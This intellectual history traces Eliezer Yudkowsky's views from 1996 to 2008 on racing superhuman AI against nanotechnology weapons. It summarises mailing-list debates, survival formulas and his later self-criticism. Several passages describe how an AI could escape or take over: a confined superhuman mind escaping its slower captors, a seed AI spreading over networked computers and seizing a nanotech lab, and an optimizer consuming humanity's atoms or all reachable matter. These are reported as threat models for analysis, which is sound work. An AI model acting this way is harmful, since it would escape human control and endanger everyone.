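# How Eliezer Yudkowsky came to rank unaligned AI above nanotechnology as a danger

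## Nanotechnology, the Singularity and Yudkowsky's first writings, 1986 to 1998

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence. Since the early 2000s he has argued that an AI more intelligent than humans would probably destroy humanity unless its builders first learn how to give it goals that are good for humans. Researchers now call an AI without such goals unaligned. In the late 1990s, as a teenager, he wanted people to build superhuman AI as fast as they could, and from about 1998 his main reason was fear that weapons made with nanotechnology would kill everyone first. Between 2000 and 2008 he came to see unaligned AI as the greater danger.

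Yudkowsky learned about the danger of nanotechnology from the engineer Eric Drexler and about the danger of superhuman intelligence from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Machines that copy themselves

Drexler laid out molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Factories melt, cut and mix matter in bulk. Drexler instead proposed machines on the scale of large molecules that would build almost any stable structure by putting atoms in place a few at a time. He called these machines assemblers, and nobody has built one.

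An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler calculated how fast a device that copies itself in 1,000 seconds would multiply. The number of devices would double 36 times in ten hours, from one to more than 68 billion. In under two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw material long before.

That growth would make goods very cheap, but it also creates the hazard Drexler called grey goo, in which self-copying machines escape by accident and consume the living world. Robert Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), described it as nanorobots turning the world's biomass into copies of themselves. Drexler thought careful designers could prevent the accident, and he worried at least as much about deliberate use. A state with assemblers could build arms very quickly, or release copiers that behave like programmable germs. He proposed an "active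 shield", a population of defensive nanomachines that would work somewhat like an immune system. Yudkowsky later became interested in whether such a shield could hold.

### The Singularity

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through a very close link between human and machine, or through biological improvement of the brain. He based the date on steady progress in computer hardware.

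Vinge reasoned that progress would speed up once minds better than ours drove it, and that this progress would include making still better minds, on a still shorter timescale. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in the 1960s and named it an intelligence explosion. Vinge called the event the Singularity because it marks the point where existing models of the future stop working. He said science-fiction writers had already run into it as a wall across the future that they could not see past.

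Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible outcome of the Singularity. He did not think governments could prevent the Singularity even if they feared it, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever makes it first. Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely use its results. Vinge replied that a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would find a way out, given years of subjective time. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine would not help, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer a more capable machine without them. In his view, people had only some freedom to choose the initial conditions.

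The essay that named the Singularity already contained a warning about superhuman AI, but Yudkowsky did not take up that warning in his first writings on the Singularity.

### "Staring into the Singularity"

Members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would extend human life and mental abilities, discussed both Drexler's and Vinge's ideas. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced two web essays there on 18 November 1996 in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He said the first would drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans must be. It also contained an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

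Ten days later he sent the list a copy of a letter he had written to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In the letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) condensed the essay's argument from computing speed into six lines. The argument starts from the premise that computers double in power every eighteen months. If computers did the research behind each doubling, it would take eighteen months of the researchers' own time. Researchers running twice as fast would therefore finish in nine months, the next time in four and a half, and so on. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so computing power would become infinite three years after machines matched human researchers.

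To date that match, he used figures of 10^17 operations a second for the human brain and 10^12 for the computers of the day. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each. Adding three more years gives roughly 2025, the date in the letter.

He did not offer this as a serious forecast, and in the same letter he called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. In August 2001, a reader used the essay to calculate that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* that the doubling argument was a metaphor and would in any case apply only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed. Once they did, he expected the climb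 to take weeks, since an AI could also improve its software and take over more hardware.

The essay's second claim, that smarter minds lie beyond human understanding, rests on a definition of smartness that Yudkowsky (1996) quoted for a sceptic on 3 December in *Re: Singularity-worship*. It defines smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He then imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", a jump after which everything once merely comprehensible is obvious in retrospect and everything once inventable is obvious. A mind that had made this jump would take in all of human knowledge at a glance, as a person takes in a picture. He admitted that he had thought of the idea in about thirty seconds. In the worst case he gave for this model, progress would run automatically, without conscious creativity, and he wrote that people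 could always go back to being mortal if that happened.

Yudkowsky arrived at the Interim Meaning of Life by tracing chains of goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. Such chains end in goals that come from evolution or upbringing, and neither source justifies them. A real meaning of life would be a goal that justifies itself. He could not find one, so he adopted the goal of creating a mind that could, confident that such a mind would also be ethical. The haste follows from this, because if no other goal is justified, nothing can count as a reason for delay.

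None of these arguments depends on nanotechnology. In the November letter, Yudkowsky treated it as a lesser technology that would arrive too late to matter much. He wrote that the scenes in *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel of a society built on nanotechnology, were unlikely because merely human minds would be long gone before nanotechnology became that familiar. He did not mention weapons or a race.

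Yudkowsky went on revising the essay. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001, opens with the question of what happens when computing speeds double every two years and AIs do the research. In October 2005 the consultant Laurel Papworth quoted more of the opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. By then the essay gave the doubling time as two years instead of eighteen months, and 2021 as the year when computing speed would match the raw processing power of the human brain. Yudkowsky added that he would personally like to do it sooner. None of these dated passages mentions a nanotechnological catastrophe, but they are openings and definitions, and he could have added a warning further down after 1997. The evidence for 1996 is better, because the announcement and the letter both summarize his case and neither mentions the danger.

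### The argument over defence

In August 1997 Nicholas Bostrom, the philosopher now known as Nick Bostrom, asked the Extropians what to do if nanotechnology became able to kill all intelligent life on Earth at some early stage, before the Singularity and before much settlement of space. He raised the idea of a world government. A member who signed himself Wax replied, in YakWaxx (1997), *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, that the technology would also supply matching defences. Wax argued that if one person in a million is a maniac, a million people can work on shields against that one.

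Yudkowsky (1997) did not believe it. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, on 25 August, he compared giving everyone nanotechnology to giving every human a set of launch buttons for the world's nuclear weapons. His main evidence was the human immune system, which learns, remembers and evolves its own defenders, but still lets through far simpler viruses. "It is easier to destroy than create!" he wrote, and concluded that a single group would have to control the technology.

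Anders Sandberg (1997), in his own *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, asked for numbers and tried to estimate how long nanomachines would need to build an atomic bomb from ordinary rock. Assuming two grams of uranium per tonne of crust, of which 0.72 per cent is the right isotope, he calculated that getting ten kilograms meant processing about 7,000 tonnes, perhaps a week's work. (This is too low by a factor of a hundred. His assumptions give nearly 700,000 tonnes, which would have strengthened his case.) He thought an engineered plague was a likelier threat than a bomb built this way, and he sketched a defence: a diamond skin, sealed compartments inside it, and patrolling devices that check each compartment and destroy any that is infected.

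Yudkowsky's reply of 26 August is the fullest statement of his case. He granted Sandberg that the defenders would have perfect detection, and argued that they could still lose. If hostile nanomachines surround a defended city and the two sides destroy each other in equal amounts, the nanomachines replace their losses from the rest of the planet while the city shrinks. An attacker who can destroy one of the city's cells can repeat the attack until none remain, which he called "destruction by induction". To survive, the defender must either have cells that nothing can break or regrow into the cleared ground faster than the attacker clears it. He considered ways this might happen, some involving exotic forms of matter, and judged that the defences needed stranger physics than the attacks did.

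Sandberg was not persuaded. He argued that binding hostile machines into an inert lump should be easier than building machines that eat them, and that simple "antibodies" that need not copy themselves would be produced faster than invaders that must. On 28 August, Yudkowsky welcomed the first point as a real advantage for defence, then wondered about explosives. He insisted that any shield must withstand nuclear weapons, because an attacker would use them. Bostrom agreed that with equal technology the sea beats the island. Mark Grant (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, pointed out that living things have been islands in a sea of microbes for billions of years.

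Nobody in this exchange could measure anything, and three years later Freitas still found that no one had attempted a systematic assessment of the risks. Yudkowsky's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker already holds most of the planet. He accepted that defenders could wipe out isolated "spores" of hostile machines, and in his "consensus" post of 4 September he said that personal immune systems would work against spores though not against seas. A lone maniac would therefore be in a weak position, so the argument is stronger when applied to governments, which he was already starting to discuss. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Give a man a fish... Give a man a nuke...*, predicted that every government would build a nanotechnological arsenal and that "a very short war" would follow. He expected governments to see any proposed shield as upsetting the balance of power, much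 as with missile defence, and thought an attempt to set one up would probably provoke a first strike. A few powers could not keep the weapons to themselves as they had with nuclear arms because, as he wrote in another of his August posts, nanotechnology reproduces and so everyone can have it.

Grey goo hardly worried Yudkowsky by this stage. He called it overrated because engineers could avoid building machines that copy themselves independently, for instance by making it take ten machines to build one. He was afraid instead of "black goo", which would be designed for attack, and of "nanowar", the war in which people would use it.

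### The recollection of 2008

Yudkowsky described this change in his 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*. He wrote that he had grown up on books that defended technology against prophets of doom, and that he took any talk of risks alongside benefits as a bid for applause or a cover for regulation. His view first began to change in "1997 or 1998", when fellow enthusiasts said that nanotechnology would be easy to manage. They talked of unassailable diamond walls, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at stake.

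He did not then reconsider the conclusions he had reached before he saw the danger. He decided that AI had to be developed at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to develop it at full speed, "but now, with a different reason".

Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory about ten years later, using his younger self as an example of bad reasoning. The list archive supports much of it. The debate took place, and the messages mention both the diamond walls and the nuclear weapons. The plan to hurry appears in the archive nine months before the danger does. The essay is less fair to the other side. Sandberg did argue that defence was easier, but he said outright that he had never claimed to sketch an invulnerable system, and he was the one who kept asking for calculations.

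The archive also shows a step that the essay leaves out. In August 1997 Yudkowsky proposed control by a single group as a remedy for nanowar, and also a "Directive of Evacuation", under which everyone would leave Earth for separate space colonies before anyone released nanotechnology. He did not yet propose AI as the remedy. The race between AI and nanotechnology entered his argument later, and by March 1999 he was putting dates and odds on it in a message that den Otter (1999) quoted back to him in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*.

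## The argument for building AI before nanotechnology, 1998 to 2001

By late 1998 Yudkowsky had decided that AI was the answer to the threat from nanotechnology. He told the Extropians list that his reason was "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists", in a message that another member, Billy Brown, quoted back to him. If nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, he wrote, grey goo would do so a few years later. He said he could not even try to slow nanotechnology down, because then Saddam Hussein would get it instead of Zyvex, a Texas company that was trying to build an assembler.

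In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the idea into a programme, which he kept revising in 2000. Under the plan, volunteers would write the core of an AI as open-source software. Businesses would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would grow as fast as the Web had. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the central work and eventually rent a supercomputer to run a seed AI. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to cause one.

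### Why nanotechnology would end in war

In 1997 Yudkowsky had argued that attackers with nanotechnology would beat defenders. He still had to explain why anyone would attack, since the Cold War had ended without a nuclear exchange. In a post of 5 January 1999, he argued that nanotechnology lacks the features that kept nuclear war in check. A state can develop it with less visible preparation, which gives rivals less warning. It is also better suited to a first strike, and whoever uses it gains more. Mutual assured destruction would therefore fail, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might launch its missiles before the nanotechnological weapons were ready.

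He credited these points to the physicist Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is in the archive of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit Drexler co-founded. Gubrud argued that such weapons would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each would feel pressure to rearm first and then to strike first. However, Gubrud was describing arms factories run by advanced AI, while Yudkowsky expected the war to come before advanced AI. Pressure to strike first also makes war more likely but not certain, and a war can leave survivors.

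Yudkowsky half admitted this in the Plan. He wrote that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages of nanotechnology or how long each would last. He thought most people would probably die and saw "a significant probability" that everyone would. He was less guarded in his posts. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a timetable starting from the arrival of nanotechnology: military goo after three months, spaceships after six, shields against accidental grey goo after a year, and shields against military goo never. In November, he told a list member that he had been reading histories of the two world wars and was increasingly convinced that people would build the weapons and then use them.

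### Why nobody could prevent it

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was dangerous, but he opposed trying to stop it. His maxim was that attempts to suppress a technology only do more damage. A member who signed himself den Otter thought the race was too important for good sportsmanship. Yudkowsky replied that attacking the researchers would remove the most careful people in the field and invite attacks on AI researchers in return. He could keep nanotechnology only from the people he could influence, and he considered them "probably the best of all evils".

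He also predicted that if Zyvex succeeded, the American government would confiscate the technology, or Zyvex would have to hide it until the company could fight the government and win, which he thought unlikely. He expected confiscation to lead to either a dictatorship or a nanowar. A dictatorship is terrible, but people survive it, and in 1997 Yudkowsky had wanted a single group to control the technology.

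In January 2001 Yudkowsky concluded that his case against suppression applied equally to AI. He wrote that the world's networked computers were already powerful enough to run an AI, so preventing one would mean moving the whole world backwards and keeping it there forever. He thought both technologies were coming and that people could influence only which came first.

### The dates

To work out which technologies could win the race, Yudkowsky gave each one a date in "CRNS" time, which stands for "current rate, no Singularity". It is the year the technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the others arrived first to speed it up. The Plan contains these dates:

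| Technology | Date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | Even odds by 2012, later revised to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that link a brain to a computer to raise intelligence | 2020 |
| People whose brains surgeons modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
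| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky wanted AI to be built before nanotechnology. He thought that at the current rate it would come about ten years too late, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010. He thought money and programmers could close the gap. He budgeted about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. With $100 million or more, he thought the project might "even be able to beat the nanowar deadline". He considered uploading to be thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up. Uploading needed a huge laboratory, and brain surgery to raise intelligence needed a hospital, whereas people could try to run an AI on a network of home computers.

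Den Otter asked why uploading would take another 25 years if, as Yudkowsky believed, nearly everything Drexler had described would follow within a year of the first assembler. Yudkowsky answered that the 2040 date for uploading assumed no nanotechnology. With nanotechnology, he estimated, uploading would take four years, but the weapons would take only three months. If those estimates are right, his answer resolves the apparent contradiction. Den Otter also could not find the 2040 date in the article Yudkowsky had cited for it. Yudkowsky checked and agreed, adding that the article was not really about uploading, though he still seemed to recall reading the estimate somewhere.

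Yudkowsky also had little evidence for his nanotechnology date. He started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015, interpolated between experts' guesses, and moved the result earlier after reports of breakthroughs and new investment. He gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. Elsewhere in the Plan he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005.

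### What each technology does for the other

Yudkowsky also argued that the order mattered because AI would help with nanotechnology, but not the reverse. When a list member asked whether an AI that came first would develop nanotechnology itself and so give people a fighting chance, he said yes. In August 1999 he imagined a seed AI on the world's computers finding a Zyvex laboratory connected to the Internet, with everything over before anyone had time to panic.

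Nanotechnology would supply computers thousands or millions of times as powerful as a human brain. In January 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who owned such a computer could build an AI by brute force, with "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom". Survivors of a nanotechnological breakthrough would still face the danger from AI in a worse form.

In the Plan, Yudkowsky had treated an AI that made up for poor design with raw computing power as a rescue if nanotechnology arrived before AI. He proposed designing a brute-force seed AI in advance, ready to run on the first nanocomputers, and called this the single most effective preparation for that case. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching vastly more moves than Kasparov could. In the 2001 post he treated the same kind of AI as a hazard, because by then he cared whether its builder knew how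 to make it friendly.

### The argument as a formula

The premises fit into one line:

Survival = p·b + (1 − p)·s

Humanity's chance of survival is s + p·(b − s), where p is the chance that AI comes before nanotechnology, b is the chance that this AI is good for humans, and s is the chance that humanity survives if nanotechnology comes first. Raising p therefore helps only when b is larger than s.

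If b is 0.5 and s is 0, haste that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the chance of survival from 20% to 30%. With the same b, that haste leaves the chance at 50% if s is 0.5, and lowers it from 62% to 58% if s is 0.7.

Yudkowsky's figures are close to the first case. In the March 1999 message that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, "probably less". He expected nanowar between 2003 and 2015, and a seed AI to surpass humans in 2020 realistically or 2006 at best. The same month, he called our treatment by superintelligences "a fifty-fifty coinflip". With b at 0.5 and s near zero, a 30% chance of survival requires p to be 0.6, which is high, since he expected the war five years before the AI. He added that, even after allowing for what had to happen first, this coin flip was about ten times as likely to end well as all other happy outcomes together. If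 AI and nanotechnology are equally likely to come first, this means s is 0.05 or less.

On 13 January 2001, Yudkowsky put nearly the same formula into words. He set s at zero ("If nanotech, we're screwed") and split b into two probabilities: that a Friendly AI can exist at all, and that whoever built the first AI would manage to make it friendly. He multiplied these by the probability that AI would arrive before nanotechnology to get humanity's chance of survival. He now thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, and he rated AI "much less risky than nanotechnology". Building AI sooner raises only the probability that it arrives first, and he did not consider in that post whether haste might lower the probability that its builders make it friendly.

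If s is near zero, the conclusion holds whether b is 0.9 or 0.1, which is why he could say that he was not being picky about the kind of Singularity he would accept. But the argument then depends almost entirely on s, the number he had the least evidence for. In the Plan he had warned against relying on this kind of reasoning when small changes in the model of the world would change the advice, as they do if s is close to b.

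### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving first, and his fallback plans amount to ways of raising s. Besides the brute-force AI, he wanted engineers to design self-sufficient space stations in advance, so that they could launch soon after nanotechnology arrived. If some people survived, someone would eventually write an AI. Another plan was to attach nanodevices to a volunteer's neurons, in the hope of making someone intelligent enough to find a solution. He conceded that such medicine is far more advanced than weapons and would probably come later. He also suggested using brain imaging to train people to notice their own rationalizations, in case a desperate government wanted to hand power to someone hard to corrupt. Finally, he suggested making sure that Zyvex knew who the Singularitarians were.

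Yudkowsky proposed time capsules of AI research in case the mere prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war. He expected such a war to set humanity back ten to fifty years but not wipe it out. Brown had argued much the same in January 1999, saying that survivors would still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky had replied that nanotechnology might recover faster than the Internet, leaving survivors in a worse position the second time.

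The Plan's space stations fit badly with Yudkowsky's other statements. When den Otter proposed escaping to Mars in March 1999, Yudkowsky put the chance of success at effectively zero. He allowed at most for a space colony sustained by nanotechnology. The Plan required the stations to exist before military nanotechnology, but his August timetable put spaceships three months after military goo. Designing in advance might have narrowed that gap, but he did not estimate by how much.

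### The objections

Brown thought the leap itself was implausible. Even a fairly specialized assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, and people would have to design all of them, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky's 1997 argument was strongest for a case in which an attacker held most of the planet before the defenders had comparable machines, and if Brown was right, that would never happen. Yudkowsky expected almost all of Drexler's designs within a year of the first assembler, but he had no estimate of the design work to answer Brown's objection, and he wrote in the Plan that he did not know how long the software would take. In March, Brown gave humanity "a very good chance" even without early AI. He still wanted to hurry, because people would go on dying until someone achieved practical immortality.

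Den Otter accepted that both technologies could kill everyone but thought Yudkowsky had ranked them the wrong way round. He compared superintelligence and nanotechnology to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He argued that people could trick, avoid or destroy grey goo because it is stupid, while a superintelligence would keep finding new ways through their defences. He wanted to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become a superintelligence himself.

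Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, but there was no chance of the goo "deciding not to eat you". In August he added that it makes no difference to the dead whether a weapon vaporizes the Earth or burns it to charcoal, and that an AI can have a conscience. On den Otter's private plan, he said that if only one human could ever become a superintelligence, den Otter had at most a one in a hundred chance of being that human. In January 2000 den Otter wrote that without evidence they had to assume a 50% chance of extinction by AI, and Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!"

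This is a good reply if nanotechnology is certain to kill everyone. Den Otter did not believe it was, so the two men disagreed about s, and the comparison between charcoal and vapour does not settle that. Yudkowsky was also less sure about AI than he sounded. In the August post he wondered whether he worried enough about people abusing AI, and whether any technology able to save the world could blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that, "with any luck", a seed AI would jump from less than human to more than human intelligence so quickly that it would never be both dangerous and controllable.

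Bostrom was objecting to Brown, who could not see why a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if it were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could die, unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical. The AI would not need to be hostile. If Bostrom is right, 0.5 is too high a value of b for an AI whose builders have taken no special care. His objection does not by itself defeat the case for haste, because even a small b is better than an s of zero. But it means that builders can raise b through their own work instead of treating it as a coin flip.

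### What happened

No nanowar had occurred by 2003 or 2015, and nobody had built an assembler by 2020, the end of the period to which Yudkowsky had assigned a 95% probability. Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible. Ben Garfinkel later listed the forecast first among Yudkowsky's failed predictions.

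Researchers have made progress since then. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed carbon at chosen positions on silicon and built small carbon structures. Their company, CBN Nano Technologies, has had help from Freitas, who wrote the 2000 study of grey goo. The work bears on the chemist Richard Smalley's old objection that an atom would stick to the tool that carried it. According to Future Timeline (2026), the tool is a molecule whose structure includes a pair of carbon atoms. The pair bonds to a prepared site on the silicon, and when the tool pulls away, its link to the pair breaks and the carbon stays on the silicon.

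This is a long way from a machine that copies itself. The experiments took place in an ultra-high vacuum and mostly at 4 kelvin, according to *Teaching Atoms to Bond*, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* says they do not amount to a molecular assembler. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that set out to design a factory based on such machines, says the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to such a factory came in 2025. In December 2026, Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* still called the factory a long-term goal.

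The predicted dates for AI were also wrong. In October 2000 the new Singularity Institute expected its AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to a forecast reproduced in a satirical forum post, *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*. But AI has since advanced much further than molecular nanotechnology, and it has begun to help with it, as Yudkowsky expected. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules into place.

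None of this tests Yudkowsky's beliefs about nanoweapons, since nobody has any. The value of s, the chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first, is as uncertain as it was in 1999. His mistake about the dates matters because it affects p, the chance that AI comes first. With nanotechnology so far off, AI was likely to come first whether or not anyone hurried. If p is already 0.95, hurrying can add at most 0.05 to it. With b, the chance of survival if AI comes first, at 0.5 and s at zero, that raises the overall chance of survival by at most 2.5 percentage points. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 while p stays at 0.95 would add 9.5 points.

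## How the plan broke down at the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2006

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky saw little reason to work on raising the chance that the first superhuman AI would be good for humans. He expected a superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it. He also argued that if nothing is right, people would lose nothing by building one. By the end of 2002 he had given up both beliefs, and so he no longer had a case for building one quickly.

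### The 1997 argument about morality

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed the argument as he remembered making it in 1997. It starts by asking whether life has any meaning, which for him meant whether some outcomes are really better than others. If none are, every outcome has a utility of zero, and building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else. Let m be the chance that life has meaning, and G the gain from building a superintelligence if it does. Then:

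Expected gain = m·G + (1 − m)·0 = m·G

If G is positive, the total is positive whenever m is above zero, so a person can act as though life is known to have meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, and Yudkowsky concluded that the problem was too hard for humans and that humans should build a mind able to solve it.

Yudkowsky had an answer for anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either doing so was right, or nothing was right and there was no reason to heed the warning.

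Philosophers commonly object that an "ought" can't be derived from pure logic, because it follows only from another "ought". Yudkowsky replied that the same argument, applied to causes, would prove that nothing exists, since causes come only from other causes. He decided that morality, existence and consciousness were linked mysteries, perhaps involving physics that human brains use but cannot understand. That gave him another reason to leave them to a superintelligence.

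The arithmetic is correct, but the argument leaves out a third case. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that "right" means whatever would compel any mind that understood it. Perhaps nothing compels every mind, but human lives still matter to humans. A superintelligence would then find no moral truth that binds it and would do something else, and people could lose everything they care about. If this case has probability k and the loss is L, the expected gain becomes m·G − k·L, which may well be negative. The answer to people who warned of extinction fails for the same reason. They can think extinction would be terrible without thinking that every possible mind must agree.

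In 2008, Yudkowsky found other faults in his earlier reasoning. He had thought of utility as a substance, so he assumed a meaningless world had to contain none of it. But the possibility of a meaningless world doesn't affect a decision as long as all its outcomes have equal utility, even if each is worth 100. He had also felt excused from defining "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously. He had been good at refuting other people but had never attacked his own position in the same way.

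Yudkowsky warned readers that he did not trust his memory of the argument and found his old writing too painful to reread. But the main idea certainly dates back to at least 1996, because his "Interim Meaning of Life" from that year was based on it.

### Friendly AI as a safeguard, 2000 and 2001

The Singularity Institute began in July 2000 with the aim of building that mind. Ben Garfinkel (2022) wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that, as he understood it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Institute. *The Plan to Singularity*, in which Yudkowsky proposed the Institute, supports this. In 2001 the Institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, to help it write a seed AI. The Flare documentation, which Garfinkel quotes, describes the Institute's mission as building "a true Artificial Intelligence" far before its time.

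By then Yudkowsky was working full time on how to give an AI a morality, and in 2001 the Institute published his long proposal *Creating Friendly AI*. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of his 2008 essays, he said that he had regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He argued at the time that builders who were unsure whether a design would be friendly should choose one they knew would be. He was not yet sure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

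In the 2008 essay he criticized himself for changing so little else. He dropped the open-source project of 1999, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money. He still wanted researchers to share all their results, and had not heard of the dispute over the same question between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi at the time of the atomic bomb. He went back over his old arguments against banning technologies. Because he had a fallback, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%. He thought he had never stopped to rethink the plan because no single step was large.

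Yudkowsky's writing from January 2001 supports his account of the haste, since he still rated AI much less risky than nanotechnology. But he also counted friendliness among the conditions for human survival, so he treated it as more than a precaution against an unlikely event.

The essay is too harsh on Yudkowsky's earlier thinking. In it, he wrote that he had formed his strategies from 1996 to 2000 in the "total absence" of Friendly AI as a consideration, and had assumed that any movement toward superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in January 1999, Billy Brown asked him for some assurance that the AI would have a decent chance of being sane if a truck hit Yudkowsky halfway through the project. Yudkowsky replied that he had put most of the major precautions into "Coding", his design document for the AI, and that sanity depended more on not doing stupid things than on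 specific precautions. Two months later, he called how superintelligences would treat us a fifty-fifty coin flip.

So he did see a danger to humans. The 1997 argument may explain why the danger did not slow him down. According to that argument, if a superintelligence killed everyone, either it would be right to do so or the deaths would not matter.

### The idea of an optimization process

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing a paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, about the makeup of the human mind and how natural selection had produced it. He thought of selection and intelligence as opposites, because selection is blind and has to try everything out in reality, while a person can imagine the results of an action before taking it. Emil Gilliam read the draft and pointed out that Yudkowsky's idea of an AI looked much like his account of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that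 a completely alien design would probably be too hard for people to build, because they could not understand it while putting it together.

Yudkowsky changed his mind while trying to write a science-fiction story, as he recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The story involved a physical effect that forces a particular outcome to occur, along with each event in the chain leading to it. The effect does not think or evolve, but like natural selection and human planning, it picks out a narrow range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

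Many AI researchers already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had misled him because it makes people imagine someone who wants things. They can then assume that this someone will judge which goals are wise or realize that its programmers meant something different, though nobody would assume this of the effect in his story.

He could now picture an AI in the same way. Information comes in, and a model predicts what each possible action would lead to. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the AI takes the action with the best expected score. In symbols, it chooses the action a that makes this sum largest:

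Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the AI does a, U(o) is the score of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A more intelligent AI predicts better and considers more actions, but this does not by itself change U. Such an AI could learn everything about morality and use it only to predict what people will do. The knowledge would guide its choices only if U already gave weight to doing right. Yudkowsky wrote that an optimizer with a suitable U would steer the future anywhere.

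Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. As far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not explain his reasoning, but this outcome would make sense if the AI was supposed to serve a goal it had yet to discover. Computers and energy help with almost any goal, so the AI would collect them while it searched, and it would never stop if there was no goal to find.

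The argument refutes the belief that intelligence is enough to make an AI moral. It doesn't establish how likely a particular AI is to end up with bad goals, since that depends on how people build it. Yudkowsky thought that only a tiny fraction of possible designs were good, and that builders would not find one unless they knew what they were doing.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated 30 September 2008, he placed this realization in late 2002. He decided he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. This was hard to admit, because AI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least claimed they could write it if paid. He had also never quite believed that the future could be lost. Even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he had thought that nothing could go wrong with the Singularity if people survived to reach it.

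He had been less confident about the date a few days earlier, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He wrote there that he was not sure what order the events had happened in, "let alone what year", and that people who were present had already corrected him once.

Yudkowsky still aimed to build an AI. By 2005 he had written a recruitment page, quoted by Garfinkel, that described the theory of AI "we're planning to use" and suggested that a few brilliant people might be enough to succeed. In 2008 he told a commenter that his past failures had kept him from writing code "as yet", and that he was preparing in case someone else had to take over.

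### What haste costs

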